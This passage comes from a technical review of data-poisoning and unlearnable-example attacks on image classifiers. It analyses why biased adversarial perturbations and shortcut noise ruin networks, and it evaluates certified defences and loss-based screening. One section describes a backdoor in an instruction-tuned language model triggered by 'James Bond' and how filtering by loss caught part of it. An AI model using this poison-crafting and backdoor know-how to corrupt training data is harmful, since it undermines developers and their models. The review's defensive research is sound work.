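The house numbers are a control, because a network can learn something about CIFAR-10 by copying another network's answers, even on irrelevant pictures. Those answers contain information about the other network's boundaries between classes. By copying, ResNet-18 reached 30.19% accuracy and GoogLeNet 40.71%, well above the 10% expected from random guessing. So part of the gain from relabelling may come from copying, but hardly all of it.

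Another experiment removed all the cat pictures from a relabelled, class-targeted set. The network still learned to recognise clean cats, even though under the three-place shift its only examples labelled "cat" were airplanes perturbed toward "cat". It could not recognise frogs, because the missing cat pictures had been the only ones labelled "frog". It tended to call frogs trucks. The pictures labelled "truck" were perturbed frogs, so the network had also learned from their visible content. Visible content and faint features both influence these networks, and their relative influence depends on what the training set contains.

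The account also explains why poisons crafted with an adversarially trained model are so weak. Such a model relies on robust features, which a small perturbation can't add. But not every adversarial example contains features of its target class. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no such features, and that a network can't learn to generalise from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights.

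### Shortcuts

Wrong-class features explain the errors, but not why the victim network relies on the perturbation rather than the visible object. A poisoned picture of a dog still shows a dog, which is enough to predict the label.

Yu and colleagues answer that the perturbation is simpler. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in the data the model is later used on, such as grass in a dataset where every cow stands in a field. They looked for shortcuts by fitting a linear model to the perturbations without the images. For each class, a linear model multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, then it picks the class with the highest total. On clean CIFAR-10 images it fitted 49.9% of the training labels. On class-targeted perturbations and on error-minimising noise it fitted 100%, and on untargeted perturbations 91.5%. The perturbations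 were almost linearly separable, even though the attacks that made them had quite different objectives.

This is unsurprising for class-targeted poisons, because all the perturbations in a class share a target, which gives them a common direction that a simple model can find.

To test whether separability is enough, Yu and colleagues built noise with no meaning. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around that corner, and expanded each coordinate into an 8-by-8 patch of pixels. The noise took less than three seconds to make and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.54% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, both well above the 1% expected by chance.

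They conclude that linear separability is sufficient for a successful attack, but one of their tests contradicts this. When they left out the patches and drew the noise pixel by pixel, the classes were still separable, but accuracy stayed high, so the attack failed. Victims randomly crop and flip their training images, and pixel-by-pixel noise presumably doesn't survive this. A shortcut has to be easy to learn even after the victim transforms the images, which is a stricter condition than separability.

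Separability isn't necessary either. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, offered their autoregressive noise as a counterexample. Zhu and colleagues later measured how well a linear model fits the training labels for several poisons:

| Poison | Fit to the noise alone | Fit to the poisoned images | ResNet-18's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
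| None | – | 47.99% | 94.45% |
| Error-minimising noise | 99.32% | 99.37% | 24.17% |
| Adversarial poisons | 86.53% | 56.96% | 11.21% |
| Autoregressive noise | 42.09% | 48.13% | 17.41% |
| MI-UE | 99.89% | 99.91% | 9.95% |

Images with autoregressive noise are no easier for the linear model to separate by class than clean ones, yet the noise ruins ResNet-18's accuracy. Across nine poisons, the rank correlation between separability and lost accuracy was only 0.03 when separability was measured on the noise and 0.28 when it was measured on the poisoned images. (A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Consistent with this, *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports that a defence that strips linear features out of the images works less well on autoregressive noise than on noise that is separable by class.

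The counterexample refutes the linear version of the theory but not the broader one. Autoregressive noise follows a simple rule relating neighbouring pixels. Small convolutional filters are good at detecting such rules, so the noise can still act as a shortcut for a network even though a linear model is poorly suited to finding it.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) avoids the problem by testing the victim itself. They moved perturbations from one image to another and checked whether the victim's prediction followed the perturbation or the picture. With autoregressive noise, the prediction matched the perturbation's label 99.52% of the time, even on test pictures the victim had never seen, which is direct evidence of a shortcut. But the match was only about 18% for a variant of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training, although that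 noise also ruins the victim. For that poison, the perturbation does not determine the prediction independently of the picture beneath it.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a linear classifier is enough to create a shortcut. They trained one on the clean images and used it to choose perturbations so that the classifier could predict the label from the perturbation alone but could get almost no information about the label from the altered image. The process took about 41 seconds for CIFAR-10 and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 12.77%, with 96.36% on the swapping test. Liu and colleagues made these perturbations without a deep network, so poisoning does not always require wrong-class features from one.

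Their explanation of why this works is less convincing. They propose that poisons of all kinds make deep networks behave more like linear models, which leaves them too simple to learn meaningful features. They measured linearity only indirectly, by how much accuracy a network loses under a one-step adversarial attack, reasoning that such attacks exploit locally linear behaviour. With half the training images altered, a step of 1/255 reduced accuracy by 44.4 points, compared with 28.0 for a network trained on clean images alone. All eight poisons they tested increased the drop in accuracy, with class-targeted adversarial poisons adding the most at this step size (25.44 points).

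The wrong-class account predicts the same result, because a network that relies on faint patterns would also be easy to attack, whether or not it was close to linear. And the half-poisoned network still had a clean accuracy of 89.73%, so it had not lost the ability to learn meaningful features.

### Lost information

Zhu and colleagues wanted a single quantity that would track the damage from every kind of poison, including those that linear separability doesn't account for. They chose mutual information, which measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent. They applied it to the features that a network computes just before its final linear layer, comparing those for clean images, $Z=g(X)$, with those for poisoned images, $Z'=g(X')$.

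Mutual information is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so Zhu and colleagues projected the features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions, estimated the dependence between each pair of one-dimensional projections by sorting the values into bins, and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, the average was 0.7122 for clean training, 0.6747 for random noise, 0.6400 for error-minimising noise, 0.5871 for adversarial poisons, and 0.4969 for MI-UE, the poison they designed to reduce mutual information. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend.

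The rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78, much higher than for linear separability, but the comparison favours mutual information. The 0.78 covers ten kinds of noise, with harmless random noise at one extreme and MI-UE at the other, while the figures for separability leave out random noise. On the same nine poisons, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70, calculated from the published numbers. It falls to 0.57 without MI-UE, which should score well by design, and with eight data points a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

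There is also some experimental support. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on mutual information while crafting error-minimising noise, the victim's accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. This is an intervention rather than just a correlation, but the penalty also changes the noise in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of mutual information.

Their own appendix contains contrary evidence. Error-minimising noise lowered mutual information by about the same amount under standard training (0.0722) and adversarial training (0.0731), but it lowered accuracy by 70 points under standard training and by half a point under adversarial training. The size of the drop in mutual information evidently doesn't determine how much accuracy falls, at least when the training method changes.

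The theoretical part of the account starts from covariance, which describes how widely the features of a class spread out. If the poisoned features of class $Y$ roughly follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma_Y$, then, according to the published theorem,

$$I(Z,Z') \le \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Y \log\det\Sigma_Y + H(Z'\mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_Y\, C_Y\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

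Here $d$ is the number of features, $H(Z'\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the poisoned features that remains given the clean ones, and $C_Y$ depends on the extremes of the class's probability density. In this formula $\epsilon$ limits how far the true distribution may depart from a Gaussian, and is not the perturbation budget. Zhu and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that the normalisation layers in modern networks tend to spread features evenly in all directions, and they argue that the method does not need it to hold strictly.

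They treat every term except the covariance as constant, so packing the features of a class closely together, as MI-UE does, should lower mutual information. The weak step is holding $H(Z'\mid Z)$ constant. Shrinking every poisoned feature to a tenth of its size would cut the covariance drastically but leave mutual information unchanged, because rescaling destroys no information. $H(Z'\mid Z)$ would fall by as much as the covariance term. (The theorem adds $H(Z'\mid Z)$, but the proof subtracts it, as the definition of mutual information requires.) The bound is a reasonable motivation for MI-UE, which works very well, but it doesn't prove that lower covariance brings lower mutual information.

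A second theorem, which also relies on Gaussian assumptions, gives an upper bound on the network's error on clean data. The bound rises as mutual information falls, but a higher bound doesn't imply a higher error.

The most interesting finding is that the poisoning hurts a deep network far more than a linear classifier. The linear classifier's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 fell from 39.13% after clean training to 36.60% after training on MI-UE images, while ResNet-18's fell by 84.50 points. Mutual information fell by 0.0377 for the linear classifier and 0.2153 for ResNet-18. Zhu and colleagues explain that a linear classifier has no feature extractor, so its features are the pixels themselves, which a perturbation of 8/255 barely changes. Deeper networks amplify small changes from layer to layer.

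They also use the result against the linear-shortcut theory, since a linear model should be the most vulnerable to a linear shortcut. The objection has some force, but they measured separability without random crops and flips, which are part of their standard recipe for training victims, so the shortcut may not have been available to the linear victim in the same form. If the poison works through wrong-class features, we should also expect shallow networks to escape adversarial poisons. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network designs that learned best from the deterministic relabelled images were also those most often fooled by transferred adversarial examples. A two-layer network probably shares few non-robust features with the ResNet-18 used to craft the poison, so it would learn few wrong-class features from it.

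### Which explanation fits which poison

The effect of consistently biased adversarial examples is best explained by wrong-class features, though the explanation is incomplete without the shortcut account. The victim learns the perturbation because the fixed targeting rule makes it a reliable predictor of the label. The victim then makes systematic errors instead of guessing because the perturbation also resembles features that occur naturally in clean pictures of another class.

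Mutual information cannot distinguish these two kinds of failure. Suppose a victim classified every clean cat as a dog, every dog as a horse, and so on, permuting all the classes. Its accuracy would be zero, but its predictions would retain all the information about the true class, since anyone who knew the permutation could reverse it. Real victims' errors are less systematic than this, but they tend toward the same pattern. In a related result, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on unlearnable data do learn useful features, and that reweighting those features can restore high test accuracy. At least some of the damage therefore lies in how the network uses its features.

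Shortcuts better explain why autoregressive noise, synthetic patches and a random pattern shared by a whole class work as poisons. None of these needs to resemble a natural class, so a clean test image lacks the cue that the poisoned network relies on. Error-minimising noise probably works the same way, since it pushes predictions toward the correct label. Mutual information is more useful as a criterion for designing poisons than for explaining any one of them.

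These experiments differ in how well they establish causes. Wang, Wang and Wang's comparison of targeting rules comes closest to showing that consistent bias has an effect, because it changes only the choice of targets and keeps the attack the same. Relabelling shows that the perturbations contain usable information about the wrong class, but it trains a different network on different labels, so it can't show that the original victim used that information. The confusion pattern suggests that it did. Linear separability is a property of the noise, so it isn't direct evidence about the victim. Comparisons between poisons change the noise, the crafting model and the training objective at once.

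A sharper test would use adversarial bugs, which fool a network without containing any features of the wrong class. If a poisoner could make them consistent within each class and easy to learn, they would predict the label. The shortcut account predicts that the victim's accuracy would still collapse, but that its errors would no longer follow the poisoner's permutation.

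## Mathematical results on when poisoning works

Alongside their experiments, Tao and colleagues analysed a model of poisoning simple enough to solve exactly. Its formulas give the victim's clean accuracy, its training loss and how much adversarial training can recover. All the percentages for this model are derived from its assumptions, not measured on networks.

### The two-Gaussian model

The model has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. An input is a list of $d+1$ numbers, each made of a mean that depends on the class plus independent Gaussian noise, taken here to have variance 1:

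$$x = y\mu + z, \qquad \mu = (1, \eta, \dots, \eta), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The first number is a robust feature, with mean $+1$ or $-1$. The other $d$ numbers are weak, non-robust features, with means $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ for some small $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.01, a classifier that uses one weak feature is right 50.4% of the time. One that uses 20,000 of them is right 92.1% of the time, more often than one that uses only the robust feature (84.1%).

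The poisoner may change each feature by at most $\epsilon = 2\eta$. It moves every weak feature by $2\eta$ toward the wrong class, so the class mean becomes $\mu_p = (1, -\eta, \dots, -\eta)$. The weak features now correlate with the wrong class, while the robust feature is unchanged.

Suppose the victim has unlimited data and finds the most accurate classifier for the data it receives. For Gaussian classes like these, that classifier multiplies each feature by its mean, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. If the training data have class mean $a$ and the test data have class mean $b$, the total multiplied by $y$ has mean $a \cdot b$ and standard deviation $\|a\|$. Therefore

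$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Clean training has $a=b=\mu$, which gives $\Phi(\sqrt{1+d\eta^2})$. For a victim that trains on the poisons and meets clean test data,

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right)$$

The robust feature contributes the 1 in the numerator, and each weak feature subtracts $\eta^2$. Once $d\eta^2$ exceeds 1, the weak features together outweigh the robust one and accuracy drops below chance. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for $\eta = 0.01$. The last column shows accuracy under the opposite poison, which strengthens the weak features.

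| Weak features $d$ | Clean training | Weak features reversed | Weak features strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.3 | 80.5 | 82.7 |
| 5,000 | 89.0 | 65.8 | 85.7 |
| 10,000 | 92.1 | 50.0 | 89.7 |
| 20,000 | 95.8 | 28.2 | 94.6 |
| 50,000 | 99.3 | 5.1 | 99.1 |

A classifier that used only the robust feature would score 84.1% in every row. At $d = 20{,}000$, the victim would gain 56 percentage points by ignoring the weak features, but nothing in its training data indicates that it should. Reversing the weak features reduces accuracy more on tasks where those features are more useful.

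A poisoner with budget $\epsilon$ can lower the means of the weak features to $\eta - \epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is at most $\eta$, this can only weaken or remove the features' correlation with the label, and clean accuracy can't fall below 84.1%. Larger budgets reverse the correlation. Accuracy falls to 50% at $\epsilon = \eta + 1/(d\eta)$, which is 0.015 for 20,000 weak features.

In this model, the shortcut that Fowl and colleagues took, attacking a clean-trained network, has the same answer as the nested problem it replaced. A clean-trained classifier has exactly the same accuracy on the poisons as the poisoned classifier has on clean data, because exchanging $a$ and $b$ leaves $a \cdot b$ unchanged and $\mu$ and $\mu_p$ have the same length. No such identity holds for deep networks.

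The model has only two classes, so each input has only one wrong class and the model can't be used to compare different permutations of the labels. It can be used to show why random targets are weak, although Tao and colleagues do not work out this case. Suppose the poisoner tosses a coin for each input and moves its weak features by $2\eta$ toward class $+1$ or class $-1$. Measured in the direction of their own class, half the inputs of each class then have weak features with mean $-\eta$ and half have mean $3\eta$, so the average is still $\eta$. The weak features are less reliable but still point to the right class on average. Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard method that weighs features by their means and covariances, cuts the weak features' weights to a ninth when $d = 20{,}000$. Its clean accuracy is 88.6%, compared with 28.2% when every shift goes toward the wrong class.

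### Strengthening the weak features

A poisoner can also move the weak features toward the correct class, raising their means from $\eta$ to $3\eta$. This is the model's counterpart of the hypocritical noise in P2 and P4. The victim gives the weak features three times their proper weight, and its clean accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+3d\eta^2}{\sqrt{1+9d\eta^2}}\right)$$

Tao and colleagues proved that, for every positive $\eta$, this poison causes more error than clean training but less than the reversal. P1 and P2 follow the same order on CIFAR-10. The damage is slight because the overweighted features still point to the right class. Accuracy never falls below 82.7%, or more than about 3.5 points below that of clean training.

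That is a poor description of P4, which reduced ResNet-18 to 13.58%. The probable reason is that the model strengthens features clean data already contain, whereas a pattern shared by a whole class can be something no clean image has. A small change to the model covers this case. Let the weak features have mean zero in clean data, and let the poisoner add $\epsilon$ to them in the direction of the correct label. The victim learns to use them, and on clean data they contribute only noise:

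$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $d = 20{,}000$, this is 63.1%. It falls toward 50% as $d$ grows but never drops below it. Accuracy under 50% requires $a \cdot b$ to be negative, so the victim must have learned features that clean inputs also contain, but with the wrong sign. This contrast supports the explanation that wrong-class features caused Fowl and colleagues' scores of 6% and 7%, though with ten classes, a victim that learned a shortcut can also score a few points below chance if it happens to predict some classes more often than others.

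### What the training loss reveals

Flipping the sign of every weak feature in clean data from the model changes the means of those features from $\eta$ to $-\eta$. The noise keeps its distribution, because a Gaussian centred on zero is symmetric. The flipped clean data therefore have the same distribution as the poisoned data, so the best classifier for the poisoned data is the clean classifier with the signs of its weak weights flipped. It classifies a poisoned input as the clean classifier would classify that input with the signs of its weak features flipped.

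It follows that the two classifiers' losses on their own training data have the same distribution. For the optimal classifier, the cross-entropy loss on one example is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the logarithm of the odds it gives to the correct label. In clean and poisoned training alike,

$$m \sim \mathcal{N}\big(2(1+d\eta^2),\; 4(1+d\eta^2)\big)$$

With 20,000 weak features, the average training loss is about 0.11 and training accuracy is 95.8%, whether or not the data are poisoned. A developer who saw only the losses couldn't detect the attack with any cut-off, high or low. Watching the loss during training wouldn't help either if the developer fits a logistic regression by gradient descent from zero weights, because flipping the signs of the features only flips the signs of the matching weights at every step, which leaves the loss unchanged.

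A classifier trained on clean data sees the same poisons very differently. Its log-odds for their labels follow

$$m \sim \mathcal{N}\big(2(1-d\eta^2),\; 4(1+d\eta^2)\big)$$

At $d = 20{,}000$, the model that has not learned from the poisons misclassifies 71.8% of them. Its average loss on them is about 2.76, compared with 0.69 for an even guess between the two classes. Loss depends on both the example and the model, so high loss makes the poisons look suspicious only when it is measured with a model that has not learned from them.

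By the same symmetry, the poisoned classifier's average loss on clean inputs is also 2.76. If a poisoned training set contained a few clean examples, too few to change what the victim learns, a filter that removed the examples with the highest losses would mostly remove clean ones.

Real images lack this exact symmetry. The perturbations can be easier or harder to learn than the natural patterns they oppose, so the training loss may be lower or higher than in clean training. With the strengthening poison, for example, weak means of $3\eta$ and $d = 20{,}000$ give the victim a training accuracy above 99.99% and losses far lower than clean data would produce. The model predicts that low loss could reveal a poison of this kind, while the reversal could be impossible to detect from the loss. Measurements are needed to show how closely real training losses follow this pattern.

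### A guarantee for adversarial training

Tao and colleagues also proved a result that needs no Gaussian assumptions. Let $D$ be the clean data and $\hat{D}$ the poisoned data, and suppose that the poisoner moved every input by at most $\epsilon$ and kept its correct label. Then for every classifier $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)\sim \hat{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(f(\hat{x}+\delta),y)\Big]$$

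The left side is the natural risk, meaning the average loss on clean data. The right side is the adversarial risk on the poisons, which adversarial training minimises.

The proof uses the symmetry of distance. If the poisoned input $\hat{x}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, then $x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $\hat{x}$. The maximum on the right is taken over all points within $\epsilon$ of $\hat{x}$, including $x$, so it is at least as large as the loss at $x$. Averaging over the data gives the theorem. The published proof applies the same idea to whole distributions, using the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the farthest any example must move to turn one distribution into the other.

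The theorem holds for any poison and any classifier, provided that the defender's budget is at least as large as the poisoner's and both are measured with the same distance. It also requires the true maximum loss within the defender's budget. In practice PGD finds a strong attack but not always the worst one, so the loss a developer observes can be lower than the right side of the inequality. Low risk on a finite training set must also generalise to new inputs, a step that Tao and colleagues leave for future work.

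Under the theorem, if the adversarial risk on the poisoned data is small, the clean risk is small too, but there is no guarantee that training will make the adversarial risk small. The bound can also be far above the clean risk, because the adversarial risk is computed at the worst point around each poisoned input, and the original input is only one of the candidates.

In the Gaussian model, the best linear classifier against shifts of up to $b$ in every feature shrinks each feature's mean toward zero by $b$, ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than $b$, and uses what remains as weights. The table applies this rule at different budgets, with $\eta = 0.01$, $d = 20{,}000$ and the poisoner's budget fixed at 0.02. All entries are errors in per cent. The second column is the bound, counted in wrong answers instead of loss, and the third is the clean error it is supposed to limit.

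| Defender's budget | Adversarial error on the reversed data | Clean error, weak features reversed | Clean error, weak features strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 71.8 | 5.4 |
| 0.005 | 11.1 | 50.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 16.1 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.02 | 16.4 | 15.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.03 | 16.6 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

With a budget of 0 or 0.005, the inequality fails, and the search around each poisoned input stops before it reaches the original. The developer sees an adversarial error of 4.2% or 11.1%, while the classifier gets at least half of clean inputs wrong.

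The theorem's condition is enough for a guarantee, but a defence can work without meeting it. Against the reversal, a budget of 0.01 is enough, which is half of what the theorem requires. The poisoner needed $2\eta$ to turn a mean of $\eta$ into $-\eta$, but the defender needs only $\eta$ to cancel the result. Tao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 are roughly consistent with this, since the best defence budget against P1 was about half the poisoner's.

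The bound still holds at larger budgets but becomes less informative. At a budget of 0.5, it puts the clean error below 30.9%, which is nearly twice the actual error. At a budget of 1, the attacker can erase the robust feature as well, and the bound rises to 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

An oversized budget can also do harm, as the last column shows. Against the strengthening poison, a budget of 0.02 shrinks the weak means from $3\eta$ back to $\eta$ and almost exactly restores the clean classifier. A budget of 0.03 removes the weak features, and the clean error rises from 4.2% to 15.9%. A developer who doesn't know the poisoner's budget therefore risks setting their own too low or too high.

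Even with the right budget, adversarial training discards the weak features and cannot undo their reversal. Its error therefore stops at 15.9%, compared with 4.2% for training on clean data. Tao and colleagues proved that, with a defender's budget of $2\eta$ and $\eta$ below 1/3, adversarial training beats standard training on both kinds of poison, but they did not claim that it matches training on clean data.

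The guarantee covers clean accuracy only. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied robust accuracy in the same kind of model and found that the effects of the two poisons were reversed. When the poisoner moves every feature by $\epsilon$ toward the wrong class, adversarial training with budget $\epsilon$ still produces the classifier that uses only the robust feature. Moving every feature by $\epsilon$ toward the correct class instead makes the same training produce the ordinary clean classifier, which does well on clean data and badly under attack. This classifier's robust accuracy is below 1% if $\epsilon = 2\eta$, the noise has a standard deviation of at most 1/3 and there are at least $3/\eta^2$ weak features.

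In this model, a budget of $\epsilon+\eta$ undoes the effect of the poisoning, and a smaller budget leaves the classifier relying on the weak features. The 2022 paper gives $2\epsilon$ as a sufficient budget for any data because, by the triangle inequality, a test input within $\epsilon$ of a clean image is within $2\epsilon$ of that image's poisoned version. A developer who wants robustness as well as accuracy may therefore need to train against perturbations twice as large as those the model will face.

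### Certified unlearnability

A person protecting photographs would like the opposite guarantee, an upper limit on what a scraper can learn. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, proposed a certificate of this kind. Ideally it would cover every network that any training method could produce from the poisoned images. They call that problem intractable, so they certify random networks in a region around a surrogate, a network that the protector trains on the poisons. The procedure has three steps:

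1. Train the surrogate on the poisoned images.
2. Make 1,000 copies, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every parameter of each copy, and measure the copies' clean accuracy.
3. Take the accuracy at a high quantile $\bar{q}$ of these results, plus a small margin for sampling error.

The quantile depends on the probability $q$ that the guarantee should hold with, and on a radius $r$:

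$$\bar{q} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the centre of the noise moves by any distance up to $r$ and one network is drawn at random around the new centre, its clean accuracy is no higher than the certified value with probability at least $q$. The proof works because two Gaussian distributions overlap heavily when their centres are close compared with $\sigma$, so a small move can make poor networks only slightly rarer. With $q = 0.9$, $r = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, the quantile is 99.4%, so the certified value comes from near the top of the sampled accuracies.

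Wang and colleagues also designed poisons to make the certified value low. They used a form of error-minimising noise with one pattern per class, and optimised it while randomly perturbing the crafting model's parameters. At the settings just given, the certified accuracy was 13.72% on CIFAR-10, 1.52% on CIFAR-100 and 1.61% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They subtracted 0.68 points from the CIFAR-10 value to make different surrogates comparable.

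The choice of poison hardly affects these certificates, which look strong because they are so close to chance. When Wang and colleagues trained the surrogates on finished poisons, the certified values on CIFAR-10 were 13.43% for their own method, 14.33% for ordinary error-minimising noise and 13.65% for a poison that changes one pixel per class. They acknowledge that noise in the parameters can itself ruin a network, so some of the low accuracy may come from that noise rather than the poison. Applying the same certification to a network trained on clean images would show how much.

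The larger problem is that the guarantee has not been shown to cover independently trained networks. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so adding noise of 0.8 to each puts a typical random copy at a distance of about 2,650 from the surrogate. In ten ordinary training runs, the differences between matching parameters had a standard deviation of 0.01, which adds up to a distance of about 33 between two runs. Wang and colleagues take such small differences as a sign that the certified region includes independently trained networks. But the certificate describes typical random draws, and a draw that close to the surrogate would be extremely unusual. Separate runs are also too far apart to fall within the radius of 1.

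In their own tests, ordinary training on the poisons gave ResNet-18 an accuracy of 2.62% on CIFAR-100 and 4.56% on the ImageNet subset, both above the certified values. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 85.03%. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the networks are not random draws from the certified region.

Another test fine-tuned an ordinary victim model on a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 training images. Its accuracy rose from 11.62% to 72.37%, and most of that recovery was possible within a distance of 1. The same attack on the certified surrogate reached only 12.98%. Wang and colleagues had trained that surrogate to tolerate noise in its parameters, which someone training on scraped data has no reason to do.

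Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, tried to avoid any dependence on particular networks. The Bayes error of a distribution is the error of the best possible classifier for it:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \max_c \, p(y=c \mid x)\Big]$$

One method estimates each image's class probabilities from the labels of similar images, then perturbs the whole dataset by gradient ascent to raise the estimated Bayes error, keeping each change within the budget. A theorem shows that the procedure does not lower this estimate if the step size is small enough. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, the estimate rose by 28%.

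This guarantee is weak. It gives no minimum increase, and it concerns an estimate whose proven accuracy falls rapidly as the number of pixel values grows. It also concerns the poisoned data, while a protector cares about accuracy on clean data.

In the two-Gaussian model, a poisoner who maximises the Bayes error can miss the more damaging poison. Reversing the weak features leaves the Bayes error at 4.2%, because the poisoned data are a mirror image of the clean data, but it cuts the victim's clean accuracy from 95.8% to 28.2% when there are 20,000 weak features. Moving the weak means to zero raises the Bayes error to 15.9%, but the victim still has an accuracy of 84.1%.

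The method may still be useful where other poisons are not. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned half of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 69.68%, compared with 91.16% for training on the clean half alone. The theorem doesn't predict any fall in accuracy.

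## Tests of screening by loss

Loss-based screening relies on bad training examples being harder for a network to fit than good ones. This holds for wrong labels, at least early in training, but mostly not for consistently biased adversarial examples, which a victim model can fit as well as clean pictures and sometimes better.

### Where high loss finds bad data

Suppose a picture of a cat is labelled "dog". A network that has learned to recognise cats from the other training pictures might give "dog" a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6. If it gives "cat" a probability of 95% on a correctly labelled picture, the loss is 0.05. Sorting the training set from highest to lowest loss therefore puts the mislabelled picture near the top, provided the network has not yet memorised its label.

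Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found indirect evidence for this in *META-SIFT*, where they tried the opposite rule on CIFAR-10. They treated low loss as suspicious and kept the pictures with the highest loss after five epochs. In the class where an attacker had flipped labels, the pictures they kept were only 69.0% clean, whereas a random selection would have been 83.3% clean, so the flipped labels must have had unusually high losses.

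In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to filter out poisoned examples by their high loss. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on ten datasets for judging the tone of short texts, to which they had added 100 negative texts that mentioned "James Bond" but had positive labels. Without a filter, the trained model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name. They then trained a model for two epochs and discarded the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, which removed half the poisoned examples. After retraining on the rest, the model misclassified 35.2% of such texts, and validation accuracy was 3.0% lower.

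The filter was useful but imprecise. The ten datasets had about 500 examples each, so it would have discarded roughly 315 examples to remove 50 poisons. Its performance also depended on how long the model had been trained. Removing half the poisons meant discarding 22.4% of the data before any fine-tuning, but 53.2% after six epochs, when the model had learned the poisons too. Discarding examples at random would have done slightly better than the filter did at six epochs.

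A high-loss filter is well suited to catching these poisons because their labels contradict their content, and Wan and colleagues found that the model took longer to learn them than ordinary examples. A biased adversarial example instead has a correct label and a perturbation that makes that label easier to predict.

Koh and colleagues based their earlier warning that poisons need not have high loss on attacks against linear classifiers. They added 3% new points to the training data and tested five anomaly filters, including one that removes high-loss points. Attacks that ignored the filters failed. Some of their own attacks first choose decoy parameters, which give a high test error but a low training loss. These attacks then look for points that lead training to the decoy parameters and have a low loss under them. With the filters in place, Koh and colleagues' attacks raised the test error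 from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on film reviews.

Their attacker had to make low loss an explicit constraint. A poisoner who uses consistent bias gets it as a by-product.

### Which model computes the loss

A developer can compute losses with a model trained on the suspect data or with a trusted model trained on clean data from elsewhere. The two models can give opposite results for the same picture.

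| Training example | Loss under a model trained on the suspect data | Loss under a trusted clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | High early, low later (measured) | High (inferred) |
| Biased adversarial perturbation | Low by the end of standard training (measured) | High (by construction) |
| Error-minimising noise | Lower than for clean data (measured) | Probably close to normal (inferred) |

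One way to screen by loss is to use the model trained on the suspect data. Fowl and colleagues' victim model misclassified almost none of its poisoned training images, so by the end of training a filter would have had hardly any errors to find. In the two-Gaussian model, clean and poisoned training give identical loss distributions, so the losses can't reveal the poisoning. Wang and colleagues recorded a much lower training loss with error-minimising noise than on clean CIFAR-10, so a filter that looks for high losses would tend to miss the poisoned examples.

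A trusted model does better against biased perturbations, because the poisoner designed them to fool a network trained on clean images. If the trusted network resembles the crafting model, it should misclassify many of the perturbed images and have a high loss on their correct labels. An adversarially trained network would probably classify them correctly, since it has learned to resist changes of this size. A trusted model would also tend to miss error-minimising noise, because a network trained only on clean images has never learned to use that noise as a cue.

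The trusted model also has a practical problem, because a developer with enough clean, labelled pictures to train it has less need for the suspect data.

A high loss under a trusted model does not prove that a picture is poisoned, because harmless examples in adversarial training can have changes of the same size and equally correct labels.

Wang and colleagues compared rules for choosing the target class. Their random rule assigns the target "deer" to about one cat picture in ten, and their $k+1$ rule assigns it to every cat picture. If PGD starts from the same point, a cat pushed toward "deer" is identical in both datasets. Yet the random rule did little damage to adversarial training, while the two consistent rules reduced robust accuracy from about 50% to between 30% and 35%. The harm comes from what the perturbations of a class have in common, which no score computed from one picture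 and its label can measure.

### ADVIN's training curves

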